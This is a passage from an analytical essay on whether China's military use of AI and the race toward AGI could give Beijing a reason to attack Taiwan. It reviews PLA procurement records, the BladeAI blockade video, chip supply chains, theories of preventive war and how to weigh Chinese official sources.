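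*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a later Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents, found that military researchers had also used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese defence systems. This method, called distillation, lets a developer transfer some of a strong model's abilities to another model at much lower cost.

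CNA (2026), an American research organisation, studied what analysts in China's military and security institutions write about kill chains, the steps from detecting a target to striking it, and "kill webs". An enemy can break a kill chain by destroying one radar or cutting one link, whereas a kill web would give the PLA other routes to the same target. CNA considers these systems a threat to American forces, so their relevance to Taiwan is an inference.

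In *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*, Kong (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post that Chinese researchers had built a satellite intelligence system in which a central AI directs a set of specialised tools. The researchers say it analyses images faster and can get around obstacles without human help. Faster analysis could help the PLA find aircraft and ships around Taiwan, but it would be just as useful in any other area that satellites cover.

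In November 2025 Taiwan's United Daily News reported that mainland researchers had simulated a war over Taiwan and estimated that China would need about a thousand drones carrying jamming equipment to suppress Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ukraine's army has relied heavily on Starlink, and Taiwan would need a backup if China cut its undersea cables. The OECD's *China Simulates AI-Enabled Drone Swarm to Jam Starlink in Taiwan Conflict Scenario* (2025) lists this research as an AI hazard, but only on the assumption that the drones would "likely" use AI. The study is good evidence that Chinese researchers work on the practical problems of fighting over Taiwan, but weaker evidence about AI. It could even be read as discouraging for an attacker, who would have to keep about a thousand drones in the air to jam one communications service.

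Another Taiwan proposal came from a civilian, Ni Yongjie, deputy director of the Shanghai Institute of Taiwan Studies. In a Chinese journal, he argued for "smart deterrence", the use of AI and related technologies to discourage both Taiwanese independence and American intervention. He said military circles were already studying the idea. He also wanted the PLA to exercise regularly beyond the median line of the Taiwan Strait, close to Taiwan's territorial waters, and to practise cutting off shipping. The fullest English account, ANI's *China’s AI-warfare plan for Taiwan*, is third-hand, summarising an Asia Times column that drew on the South China Morning Post.

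The headline overstates the proposal. In ANI's version, Ni is specific about the naval exercises but says little about what the AI would do. He presents AI as an addition to nuclear and conventional deterrence, meant to keep Taiwan from separating. Even if the party leadership had adopted all of his article, it would still be evidence for AI as an instrument (role 4).

### Systems on show

In August 2026 China unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" for coordinating mass air strikes. Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post, says the system helps commanders and pilots rank targets and divide aircraft and weapons among them. Neither the system's name nor Semafor's description mentions Taiwan, but large-scale air strikes are one of the PLA's main options against the island, so there is fairly strong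 reason to infer that the system is meant for use there. The unveiling is weaker evidence of how well the system works, because armies display new systems partly to impress their enemies.

The Chinese firm DataExa launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023. The newsletter chinatechnosphere, in *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, lists its functions as answering questions, planning missions, allocating forces, improving operations and compiling intelligence. The newsletter also says PLA units already use Tianji to reach decisions in seconds, but its account relies on DataExa's own claims about the product.

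The most explicit example is a video from BladeAI, a start-up in Shaanxi province. Britain's Daily Telegraph reported on it on 1 December 2026, after Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations found it and passed it to the newspaper. The video lasts less than three minutes and had been on the company's website since September. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) gives a detailed account in *電訊報：中國AI模擬封台 首攻雷達飛彈* ("Telegraph: China's AI simulates a blockade of Taiwan").

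In the video, BladeAI's software plans a 48-hour air and sea blockade of Taiwan in nine stages. It starts with the mission's goals and the weapons available, then analyses Taiwan's defences and the weather. Next it ranks the targets by value and vulnerability, with an early-warning radar station at the top, followed by nine batteries of Patriot missiles and the air bases at Chiayi and Hualien. Halfway through, the words "kill chain generation" appear in Chinese. Finally, the software offers conservative, aggressive and balanced plans and recommends the balanced one, which it predicts would destroy 80% of the Patriots and damage the runways of both bases.

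The plan has large gaps. Weber noticed that it includes no cyber operations and omits the possibility that the United States or Japan might intervene. It also has little on China's navy, which is odd for a blockade. Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks the narrow scope may be deliberate, to suit teaching at a military academy. BladeAI had advertised selling the software's target-recognition module to such an academy, and recently removed that wording from its website.

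Nouwens' explanation seems the best one, because a classroom exercise could ignore the American navy but no serious plan for blockading Taiwan could. The video therefore shows what a supplier thinks the PLA wants to see, and the PLA apparently bought at least one part of the product. The only war aim it points to is Taiwan itself. The four leading targets are all air defences and air bases, and a blockade is meant to force the island to submit, regardless of who owns its chip factories.

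### Propaganda and cyberattacks

The PLA also wants AI for influence operations. Probasco and colleagues found requests for technology to create and detect deepfakes, and for tools for psychological warfare and "cognitive targeting", which means tailoring messages to affect how particular people think. There was also a request for DeepSeek to support "psychological attack". Taiwan is an obvious audience, because its people speak Mandarin and Beijing would much prefer their surrender to a landing. But the PLA could also use such tools against foreign troops or at home, and a request for a deepfake generator does not prove that anyone has used one on Taiwanese voters.

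Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced on 13 August 2026 that it had detected AI-assisted cyberattacks on government agencies the month before, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). The ministry said that the attacks came from overseas and that the agencies had successfully "handled" the incident.

The July attacks were described as coming from overseas, but no confirmed evidence ties them to the PLA. Beijing's hackers are natural suspects because Taiwan often accuses them of attacks. Knowing which AI model was used would not identify the attacker either. A few weeks later, intruders broke into several large South Korean banks using a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, but anyone can download such tools. If the PLA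 was behind the July attacks, they would be the only case described here in which it had used AI against Taiwan, rather than requesting, studying or displaying it.

### How much of this would work in a war?

In *Peace Disease*, a study for CSIS, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) doubt that the PLA could make full use of its new equipment. They interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India, Australia and the Philippines who had dealt with the PLA directly. They deliberately focus on the PLA's weaknesses because they think most analysts concentrate on its strengths, but they also say that China has improved in almost every area.

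The PLA is seeking to use AI in several of the areas where it is weak. Jones and colleagues expect it to struggle with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, hitting and checking targets that were not on a list before the fighting began. Among the main targets in BladeAI's video, the runways and a mountain radar station don't move, so planners can prepare those strikes years ahead. Patriot launchers can move, so a plan to destroy 80% of them depends on finding them again after they have. Kill webs and faster satellite analysis are meant to solve this problem, but a published paper on the subject doesn't show that the PLA has solved it.

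The PLA's many requests for ways to detect American submarines are also probably better evidence of a weakness than of a capability. Jones and colleagues call submarine and anti-submarine warfare an "Achilles' heel" of China's navy, though one the navy is trying to fix.

Other weaknesses would be harder for software to fix. PLA units have both a military commander and a political commissar, which Jones and colleagues expect to slow decisions and cause confusion in battle. A planning system that offers three options in seconds saves little time if the two officers disagree about them. Forces from different services still have trouble working together. The PLA's AI also depends on networks, which the CSIS study recommends that the United States attack aggressively in a war.

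Jones and colleagues also list falsified training certificates, maintenance records and evaluations among the PLA's problems, which adds to the risk that flattering data will skew its software's results. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) compares that danger to Russia's miscalculation in Ukraine. No public source shows how well any of these systems would perform, and the PLA may not know either, as it has not fought a major war since 1979.

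### Does any of it need AGI?

None of the tasks in these records requires AGI. Current software can find a ship in a satellite image, translate a document and rank a list of air bases, though imperfectly. The PLA asks for specific general-purpose models that already exist, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and often wants the finished system within six months.

The scale is also too small for an attempt to build AGI. The military laboratory wanted 16 chips, while companies that train the most advanced models use tens of thousands or more. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, rather than the Chinese government, develop the country's most capable models, and that the PLA then adopts them. A secret military project could exist, but it would need a lot of computing power and many of the same scarce engineers as the commercial laboratories, and these records show no sign of one.

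AGI would be useful to the PLA, probably most of all for predicting world events and advising commanders, where current AI is weakest and mistakes would do the most harm. But AGI would still be an instrument (role 4) in that work. Whenever researchers or companies mention Taiwan, they describe AI as a way to blockade the island, cut its communications or deter it from independence.

The main evidence that AI might matter in another way concerns nuclear weapons. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 Chinese studies and found that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike China's nuclear missiles, according to *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Beijing could no longer hide enough missiles to retaliate after an attack, it would lose its main protection against American nuclear threats, including during a war over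 Taiwan. A state might go to great lengths to prevent that, and a war to stop American AI would be a war of denial (role 2).

The researchers' fear is far from such an aim. It concerns AI that finds missiles, which need not be AGI, and China could respond by building more missiles, moving them more often or putting more of them on submarines. Any of these would be far safer than attacking the United States. Baptista found that Chinese military researchers also learn from the American models they fear. They would therefore lose something if American progress stopped. Still, the fear gives Beijing a reason to worry about how far American AI will advance, and it would worry even without a claim to Taiwan.

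## Could the competition over AGI give Beijing a reason to attack Taiwan?

Beijing's official statements on Taiwan do not present AGI or chips as a reason to use force. Those who think either could become one are mostly American, and they argue mainly from what China would gain. In their scenarios, China might capture TSMC's factories to get advanced chips, destroy or blockade them to slow American AI, or go to war for the island before an American AGI made taking it impossible.

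Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the US House Oversight Committee in September 2025 that current trends pointed to human-level AI by 2029. He also said that a Chinese takeover of Taiwan would cause a "global depression" because Beijing would cut off the supply of chips. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* suggested that China's leaders might accept a depression if they came out of it far stronger. None of the testimony it quotes makes that claim about Beijing's motives.

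### Seizing the factories

The argument for seizure depends on four premises. China must be short of advanced chips. The PLA must be able to capture TSMC's factories more or less intact. The factories must keep running under Chinese control. And China must have no easier way to get the computing power.

China does have a shortage of advanced AI chips. Since October 2022, Washington has restricted sales to China of the most powerful ones and of the machines that make them. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025), a Lawfare article, quotes the head of Huawei's cloud business as admitting that "nobody will deny that we are facing limited computing power in China". DeepSeek's chief executive has called the lack of advanced chips his company's biggest challenge, and the article reports that the company delayed a model because of it. In August 2026 the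 Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also judged that the controls had constrained Chinese AI. Even so, China's best models trail the American ones by only months.

Capturing the factories intact would be hard because the fighting could damage them, or the defenders or their allies could sabotage them. insideHPC's *Chip Geopolitics* (2022) reports that two American military scholars proposed destroying TSMC's plants if China invaded, to make Taiwan "unwantable". The PLA would have to secure the sites before anyone carried out such a plan, and the Department of War's account of Chinese military options does not suggest that the PLA is preparing to do so.

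Even undamaged factories would probably stop, because a production line can't run if one type of machine or chemical is missing. To make a chip, machines coat a blank silicon wafer with a thin film and a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern into the film and inspect the result. They repeat this cycle for dozens of layers, which takes about three months for an advanced chip. Another plant then packages the processor together with memory chips.

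| What production needs | Where it mainly comes from | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns | ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker | Machines would run until they needed parts or repairs that only ASML can supply |
| Machines that deposit, etch and inspect layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Japanese companies | Breakdowns at any step would halt the line |
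| Light-sensitive chemicals and pure silicon wafers | Largely Japan | Production would end when stocks ran out |
| Software for designing chips | Mostly American companies | Engineers would struggle to bring new designs into production |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | South Korea and the United States | The factory could make processors but not complete AI chips |
| Experienced engineers | Taiwan | More chips would come out faulty, and new problems would go unsolved |
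| Steady electricity | Taiwan, mostly from imported fuel | A sudden shutdown would damage equipment |

Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, made the fullest version of this case in 2022. It cited an industry report that found at least 50 points in the supply chain where production is concentrated in one region, most of them in the United States or allied countries. It also cited a 2021 finding by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that repairs after an uncontrolled shutdown could take months or years. TSMC's chairman at the time, Mark Liu, told CNN in July 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable. According to a Chinese-language summary of the interview on the Taiwanese fact-checking site Cofacts, he also said chips might not be the main worry in a war, because the whole rules-based order would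 collapse.

The commission limited its judgement to the short term. Over many years, Chinese engineers could learn from the captured machines, and China's own toolmakers might replace some of the missing suppliers. Designs would be less of an obstacle, because TSMC has already made AI chips that Huawei designed and bought through shell companies. But China would be repairing old factories while its rivals built better ones, so the captured factories would be of little help in a race to AGI that might last only a few years.

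TSMC's factories would be more likely to survive if Taiwan gave in without a fight. The Baker Institute (2024), a research centre at Rice University in Texas, calls a coerced takeover of TSMC "Silicon Škoda Works", after the Czech arms maker that Germany took over in 1939. Freymann (2026), in *The Real Threat to Taiwan*, describes how Beijing might begin. Chinese coast guard ships would start "customs inspections" near Taiwan's ports, and shipping companies and airlines would comply because they would lose their insurance if they resisted. Chips would still reach American customers, but TSMC's engineers would find it hard to get exit visas. Beijing would then have leverage over the industry without having damaged it.

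Foreign suppliers could still stop deliveries to TSMC, but that would also cut off Nvidia and Apple, so the suppliers' governments would hesitate. Most of the objections to seizure don't apply to this scenario because it avoids a war. Chips are also only part of the reason for acting here. In Freymann's account, Beijing's larger purpose is to show every country in the region that it can control their trade.

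### Cheaper ways to get computing power

China has several other sources of computing power, none of which would require an invasion.

Washington now allows Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, though not the much more powerful B300. But Beijing restricted H200 imports, so it is hard to believe that China would go to war for chips. Even if Beijing wants chips that no foreigner can cut off, seizing TSMC's factories would not provide them, because the factories depend on foreign suppliers at almost every step.

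China also gets chips from smugglers. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over the illegal export of 130 servers containing B300 chips. Customs officers stopped 56 of the servers, and the other 74 reached buyers in China, according to the Institute for the Study of War. At the usual eight chips per server, those 74 held about 600 chips, which is far too few to train a leading model but more than enough for a small military project.

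Chinese companies also rent computing power in overseas data centres. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times (November 2026) that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely. That would be a serious setback for a company in a fast-moving field, but it looks like a weak reason for war, because an invasion would delay Moonshot too.

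Chips made in China are the only source that Washington can't cut off. They lag behind Nvidia's in performance, and Chinese factories struggle to make them in large numbers without the best lithography machines. Progress has often fallen short of Beijing's plans. In 2020, Chinese companies made only 5.9% of the chips used in China, against a target of 40%. Defense Priorities argues that Beijing's continued pursuit of self-sufficiency, along with its poaching of Taiwanese engineers, implies that it does not expect to seize Taiwan's chip industry soon. A cautious government might prepare both to make its own chips and to take Taiwan's factories, but spending so much on domestic production would make less sense if Beijing expected to control TSMC in a few years.

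### What Chen Wenling said

The most quoted Chinese remark in favour of seizing TSMC comes from Chen Wenling, then chief economist of the China Center for International Economic Exchanges. On 30 May 2022, at a forum held by a financial research institute at Renmin University in Beijing, she said that if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" on China like those on Russia, China must take back Taiwan. The Chinese news site Guancha published her remarks a week later. In Bloomberg's English version, carried by the Taipei Times, she added that "we must seize TSMC" as part of rebuilding China's supply chains.

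Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar* gives more of the passage and a softer translation, "get hold of TSMC". In it, she called TSMC one of several companies that originally belonged to China, complained that it was moving production to the United States by building six plants there, and said that China absolutely could not let the move succeed.

Chen's words connect TSMC with taking Taiwan more directly than anything in the official texts. They are also conditional on sanctions, which TSMC would help China survive. She was speaking about supply chains in general, before the chip controls of October 2022 and before ChatGPT. Neither translation mentions AI. eeNews Europe's *China must seize TSMC if the US tightens sanctions, says economist* suggests she may have been warning Washington and answering the American proposal to destroy the factories.

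China's main economic planning agency oversees her institute, so she was closer to the government than most academics, but she did not belong to the party leadership and had no say over the PLA. Her remark is good evidence that someone in Beijing's policy circles could call publicly for taking TSMC, but much weaker evidence that anyone with authority over a war agreed with her.

### Destroying or blockading the factories

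Denying the United States Taiwan's chips would be easier for the PLA than capturing the factories intact, because destroying them would be enough. But the strategy would make sense only if American AI depended on Taiwan, the United States could not replace the chips in time, and the loss hurt American AI more than Chinese AI. Beijing would also have to be willing to accept the consequences.

The United States depends on Taiwan for advanced AI chips. TSMC makes the vast majority of Nvidia's most powerful chips there, and an opinion article in The Wall Street Journal (2026) called the island the "factory floor" of American leadership in AI. TSMC's plant in Arizona began making advanced chips in 2025, but Powers-Riggs and Bresnick noted that year that those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. They thought the United States was unlikely to become much less dependent on Taiwan before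 2030.

They argue that each new plant in Arizona reduces the damage that an attack on Taiwan would do to American AI, so a leadership that wanted to do that damage would have a reason to act soon. They add that politics would remain the main influence on Beijing's decision, with AI as an additional incentive.

It is uncertain how long a cutoff of Taiwanese chips would hold back the United States. An industry study cited by Defense Priorities estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and $350 billion. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post whose writer claims no expertise on China, cites one estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a much gloomier estimate that global processor production would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

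The chips already in American data centres would keep working if an attack cut off supply from Taiwan. If AGI is very close, American companies might finish it with those chips, and if it is far off, they would have time to rebuild their supply. Attacking Taiwan to deny America chips therefore makes sense only in the narrow case where Beijing thinks AGI is far enough away for the next few years of chips to matter, but near enough for the delay to be decisive.

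It is also unclear which country would lose more. China relies on TSMC for the Nvidia chips that its companies buy, smuggle and rent, and Washington would certainly end legal sales in a war. The forum post points out that the United States would still have TSMC's factories in Arizona and Intel's own, while China's factories might escape serious damage unless American forces bombed them. The balance would then depend on how fast each country could expand chip production at home. The war could slow both countries and still leave the United States ahead.

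China would badly damage its own economy for that chance. Defense Priorities cites a RAND estimate that a year of severe war would shrink China's economy by 25% to 35% and the American economy by 5% to 10%. The think tank still doubts that economic damage would deter Beijing from fighting for unification, which it sees as the party's main goal. Even if Beijing would accept that damage for unification, it may not accept it to delay American AI, a goal with no comparable place in the party's history or promises.

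The American proposal to destroy TSMC's factories might deter China from attacking if it wanted to capture them. But if China's aim was to deny the factories to the United States, it would welcome the proposal, because the Americans would destroy them themselves.

Beijing can also hurt Taiwan's chip industry without using military force. In August 2026 China was delaying shipments of quartz and germanium materials to Taiwan, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised by the Institute for the Study of War. Chip equipment makers faced delays of several months, and one Taiwanese executive said there was no alternative source of quartz pure enough for the industry. This is the only Chinese interference with Taiwan's chip supply chain described here. It was reversible, Beijing could deny that it was deliberate, and it stopped well short of cutting off the United States. A customs quarantine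 of the kind Freymann describes would be a much bigger step in the same direction.

### Fighting before a rival has AGI

A country may start a preventive war because it can't trust a rival that is about to become much stronger. The rival can promise not to abuse its strength, but nothing would force the rival to keep that promise later. The country may then prefer a risky war now to a hopeless position afterwards. Beijing might fear that AGI would give the United States such good weapons, defences and industry that China could never take Taiwan.

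To act on that fear, Beijing would have to believe that AGI was near, that it would be decisive, and that a war over Taiwan could stop the United States from building it. Taking the island first would not be enough, because if AGI were as powerful as the argument assumes, a United States that later built it could reverse the conquest.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined three scenarios in which pressure to attack preventively could lead to war and concluded that the probability was low in absolute terms. A RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI found the danger greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The danger would also increase if they expected rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

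#### Does Beijing think AGI is near?

There is little public sign that the competition over AGI gives Beijing a reason to attack Taiwan. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of how far Chinese policy is pursuing AGI and finds a messy mixture of all four. It concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's priorities but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), likewise think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Powers-Riggs and Bresnick suggest that Beijing may be betting that the excitement about AGI is overblown.

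Defense One mentions state-run Chinese media among those who increasingly expect AGI by 2029. This is weak evidence of the leadership's views, because state media report many foreign predictions. The leadership showed no similar urgency in October 2026, when it left AGI off its list of future industries.

Beijing could change its mind quickly. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues report that the estimated dates have since moved much closer and that many experts now expect AGI within a decade. They also think AI may already be starting to speed up its own development, because coding agents have become so important in building new systems. China's leaders can see this progress too, and Xi's question in July 2026 about living with "thinking machines" suggests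 that he has at least noticed it.

But even a government that believed AGI was near would have little reason to start a war if it expected to get AGI a few months after its rival, and Chinese laboratories are months behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that China might not risk an attack if it thought it had a good enough chance of winning the race itself. A delay of a few months would matter far more if the first AGI could improve itself so fast that nobody else caught up. Beijing's published texts on AI contain no such forecast.

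#### Does it think AGI would be decisive?

Experts disagree about whether AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence. In a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not end the fear of nuclear retaliation that keeps great powers from invading each other. To disarm China, the United States would have to destroy nearly all of China's nuclear weapons at once. It could not rehearse the attack under real conditions, and China could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and systems cut off from outside networks.

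If Fearon is right, China's survival would be safe, which would remove the most desperate reason for a preventive war. His argument is less reassuring about Taiwan, because nuclear weapons can protect China from invasion without helping it invade anyone else. If an AGI let the United States sink every landing ship in the Strait, China would be unable to invade Taiwan even with its nuclear deterrent intact.

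CNAS adds that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, which might not be possible in some fields. Beijing appears to take a similar view of AI in general, since its policy stresses putting the technology to use.

In the same RAND collection, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so an exaggerated fear of AGI could cause a war as easily as a justified one. Rendall and colleagues think mistakes are likely. Nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missiles, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. Of the fears Chinese military researchers have expressed, the fear that American AI could find China's nuclear missiles seems the most likely to become a motive for preventive war.

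#### Could a war over Taiwan stop it?

This belief is the hardest of the three to defend, because an attack on Taiwan would cut off future chips but leave American laboratories, researchers and data centres untouched. It would also probably frighten Washington into spending more on AI and guarding it more closely.

A government set on stopping American AGI would have more direct methods than attacking Taiwan. Some American strategists expect rival states to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects, by cyberattack or, in extreme cases, by bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* casts China as the saboteur and the United States as the leader in AI for simplicity. It notes that the same logic applies to any pair of rivals, so it is not evidence that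 China has such a plan. China could also steal the research, which *The Manhattan Trap* treats as an alternative to attack because it would let China keep pace with an American project without having to destroy it.

Choosing when to attack would be just as difficult, because China would have to either fight over a technology that might never arrive or wait for proof, by which time it would be too late.

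*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would do best by cooperating, but each gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. In this model, betrayal means sabotage, and both countries choose it. The option of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation less stable. The result depends on how much each side values each outcome. Root supplies those values himself, so the model can show how a war might make sense to Beijing, but not whether Beijing sees it that way.

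Burdette and Demelash think a country is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. If the United States gets AGI first, it would have a monopoly to protect. CNAS already recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Chinese planners who read that could reasonably conclude that China was the more likely target.

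To reduce such fears, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that Washington show convincingly that it would not use advanced AI to trample other countries, and suggests that even a modest increase in their confidence might keep them from attacking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Agreeing to talks is what one would expect of a leadership that sees AI as something to manage over years, though a government planning a surprise attack might also agree to them as cover.

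### How much of this is based on Chinese evidence?

Most of these writers know more about American fears and incentives than about anything said in Beijing. Those who cite Chinese evidence generally use it to show that China wants advanced AI or lacks chips. They infer the link to war.

| Source | View of Beijing's motive | Chinese evidence cited |
|---|---|---|
| Defense One | Might accept a depression for a lasting lead in AI | State media's interest in AGI and China's AI goals |
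| Powers-Riggs and Bresnick | AI could strengthen a mainly political motive | Executives on the chip shortage, and Beijing's AI policy |
| Defense Priorities | TSMC is a weak reason to invade | Chen's remark and China's record in making chips |
| Freymann | Beijing may prefer a quarantine, partly for control over chips | Military exercises and Xi's 2049 goal for rejuvenation |
| CNAS | AGI matters to Beijing but does not dominate its policy | China's approach to AI, with speculation about the future |
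| Burdette and Demelash | Preventive war over AGI is unlikely | None in their summary, which reasons from scenarios |

States sometimes act on motives they never state, so their incentives can be useful evidence even without an official statement. But the incentives here conflict, and none of these writers cites a Chinese leader or military planner who recommends war to gain AGI or to stop the United States from gaining it. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo argues that the belief in a winner-take-all race comes from Washington, and warns that this belief could make a conflict over Taiwan more likely.

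AGI could also become a war aim after a war has begun. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China may well attack for the old political reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. Leaders might then recognise its importance in the middle of the war, when they have already accepted the losses that come with fighting and have fewer reasons to hold back. They might start bombing chip factories and data centres far from Taiwan. Beijing, which had gone to war only for the island, would then also be fighting to deny its rivals AGI.

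## How much do public writings reveal about secret war plans?

No Chinese leader has publicly named AGI as a reason for war, but a government planning such a war would be very unlikely to announce it. Public writings are good evidence of policies that the party needs many people to carry out, but much weaker evidence of a decision that Xi and a few generals could keep to themselves.

Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes three channels the party uses to pass information. Officials argue over proposals in an internal channel (内部, *neibu*), which circulates restricted documents. The leaders then use an open channel (公开, *gongkai*), which includes the party's newspapers, to announce what they have agreed. Secrets, which would include a war plan, travel in a classified channel. Wang leaves this channel out of his study because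 outsiders know so little about it.

### How specialists rank Chinese sources

Specialists assess how much authority a public text has before they interpret it. *China's Military Strategy for a 'New Era'* (Wuthnow and Fravel, 2022) divides military sources into two grades. White papers, party documents and statements by defence spokesmen are authoritative because they give the official position. Publications by PLA institutions, or by insiders likely to know the subject, are "authoritative but not definitive". Company advertising fits neither grade and belongs below both because its purpose is to sell.

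| Kind of text | What it can show | What it can't show | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and central documents | Policy that the party wants carried out | Secret orders, or the arguments behind a decision | Xi's speeches, the AI+ plan |
| The CMC's strategic guidelines | Whom, where and how the PLA prepares to fight | Very little while the contents stay secret | The 2019 guideline, known only indirectly |
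| Doctrinal textbooks | What senior officers learn | Current war plans | *Science of Military Strategy*, 2020 edition |
| Signed PLA Daily articles | Ideas that the CMC's newspaper will print | Whether the leaders agree | Rong and Hu on AGI |
| Academic journals | Problems that researchers are working on | Whether the PLA has adopted a solution | Studies of the kill chain |
| Company advertising | What a supplier hopes the PLA will buy | What the PLA plans or owns | BladeAI's blockade video |

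The PLA's purchase requests are hard to place in this ranking. They have little to do with high strategy, but a unit probably wants what it offers to buy.

The strategic guidelines, the closest thing China has to a national military strategy, would reveal the most about how it plans to fight. Fravel (2018) writes in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* that each one identifies the main opponent, the main geographic direction, the form of war to prepare for and the basic principles for using force. The CMC's staff drafts them with very little civilian input, and the party's leader approves them as the commission's chairman.

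China has never openly published the contents of a new guideline, so specialists reconstruct them from other texts. After the CMC adopted one in 2019, Wuthnow and Fravel checked whether PLA sources used new terms for any of its components. Apart from the strategy's name, they found no change in terminology that would suggest a major change in strategy, and they concluded that the CMC had mostly relabelled the 2014 guideline. This finding is reassuring about 2019, but it doesn't cover any changes made since ChatGPT's release three years later.

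Some secrets are eventually published. In January 1993 Jiang Zemin, then the CMC's chairman, introduced a new guideline at an enlarged meeting of the commission. He told its members that the "focal point of military struggle" was to prevent a major incident of Taiwan independence. Fravel quotes the speech from a collection of Jiang's works published in 2006. The aim Jiang gave his commanders in private was much the same as the one Beijing wrote into the Anti-Secession Law 12 years later. This is only one case, and the party's editors chose what to publish, but it is some evidence that Beijing's real aims in a war over Taiwan need not differ from its stated ones.

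*Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior officers, gives outsiders a more recent view of the PLA's thinking. Joel Wuthnow, in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook*, points out that the book is not doctrine, but he thinks its authors probably had access to classified material, including the guidelines. The 2020 edition, from China's National Defense University, gives more space to intelligentized warfare than the 2017 edition did. It adds that the "intelligentized features" of modern local wars are becoming more apparent, and it calls for intelligentized equipment for the navy. In these additions, AI is an instrument of war (role 4). But the edition is too old to show what the university now teaches about AGI.

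The authority of signed articles is harder to judge. In the party's main newspaper, the People's Daily, editorials have the most authority, followed by articles signed "commentator" and then by everything else. Wang's example of a less authoritative text is an essay on Xi's "Chinese Dream" by the head of the party's history office. The official was probably the country's leading authority on the subject, but he signed the essay with his own name and published it in a Beijing city newspaper, so Wang reads it as one influential man's view.

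Specialists disagree about some of these grades. Many People's Daily articles on foreign affairs appear under the name "Zhong Sheng", a pun on "voice of China". Michael Swaine first called them "quasi-authoritative" but later placed them at the upper end of the non-authoritative sources, according to The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). Wang considers them authoritative but often alarmist.

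Lim notes that nothing appears in the PLA Daily without institutional approval. He infers that the newspaper can show what the PLA is committed to as an institution, but not what its officers privately believe. This inference is more reliable for a message the newspaper has repeated for years, such as that human commanders have final authority over AI. It is less so for a single essay, because an editor can approve an article for discussion without endorsing it. Alice Miller adds in *Valedictory* that scrutiny of public media varies widely. The paramount leader himself reviews some commentary, while other pieces get only a light edit and depend on the author's self-censorship.

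### Why set phrases matter

Party leaders announce many decisions in set phrases, or *tifa* (提法). China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) stresses that the party always uses them deliberately. According to Wang, a genuine *tifa* expresses a political judgement, and party media repeat it word for word. It can be traced to a leader or a leading body, and it appears in major party documents. It often also reconciles two goals that seem to conflict.

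Small changes in wording can signal changes in policy. Before 2013 the party gave markets a "fundamental role" in allocating resources. After drafting that reportedly took 200 days, it gave them a "decisive role". Officials knew from this change that the leadership wanted less interference in the economy, though most readers would hardly notice it.

A set phrase is closer to an instruction than an essay, which commits only its author. Officials repeat set phrases to show loyalty, so a phrase's spread roughly indicates how far the party has accepted the policy behind it. When officials don't repeat a leader's new phrase, he may be meeting resistance.

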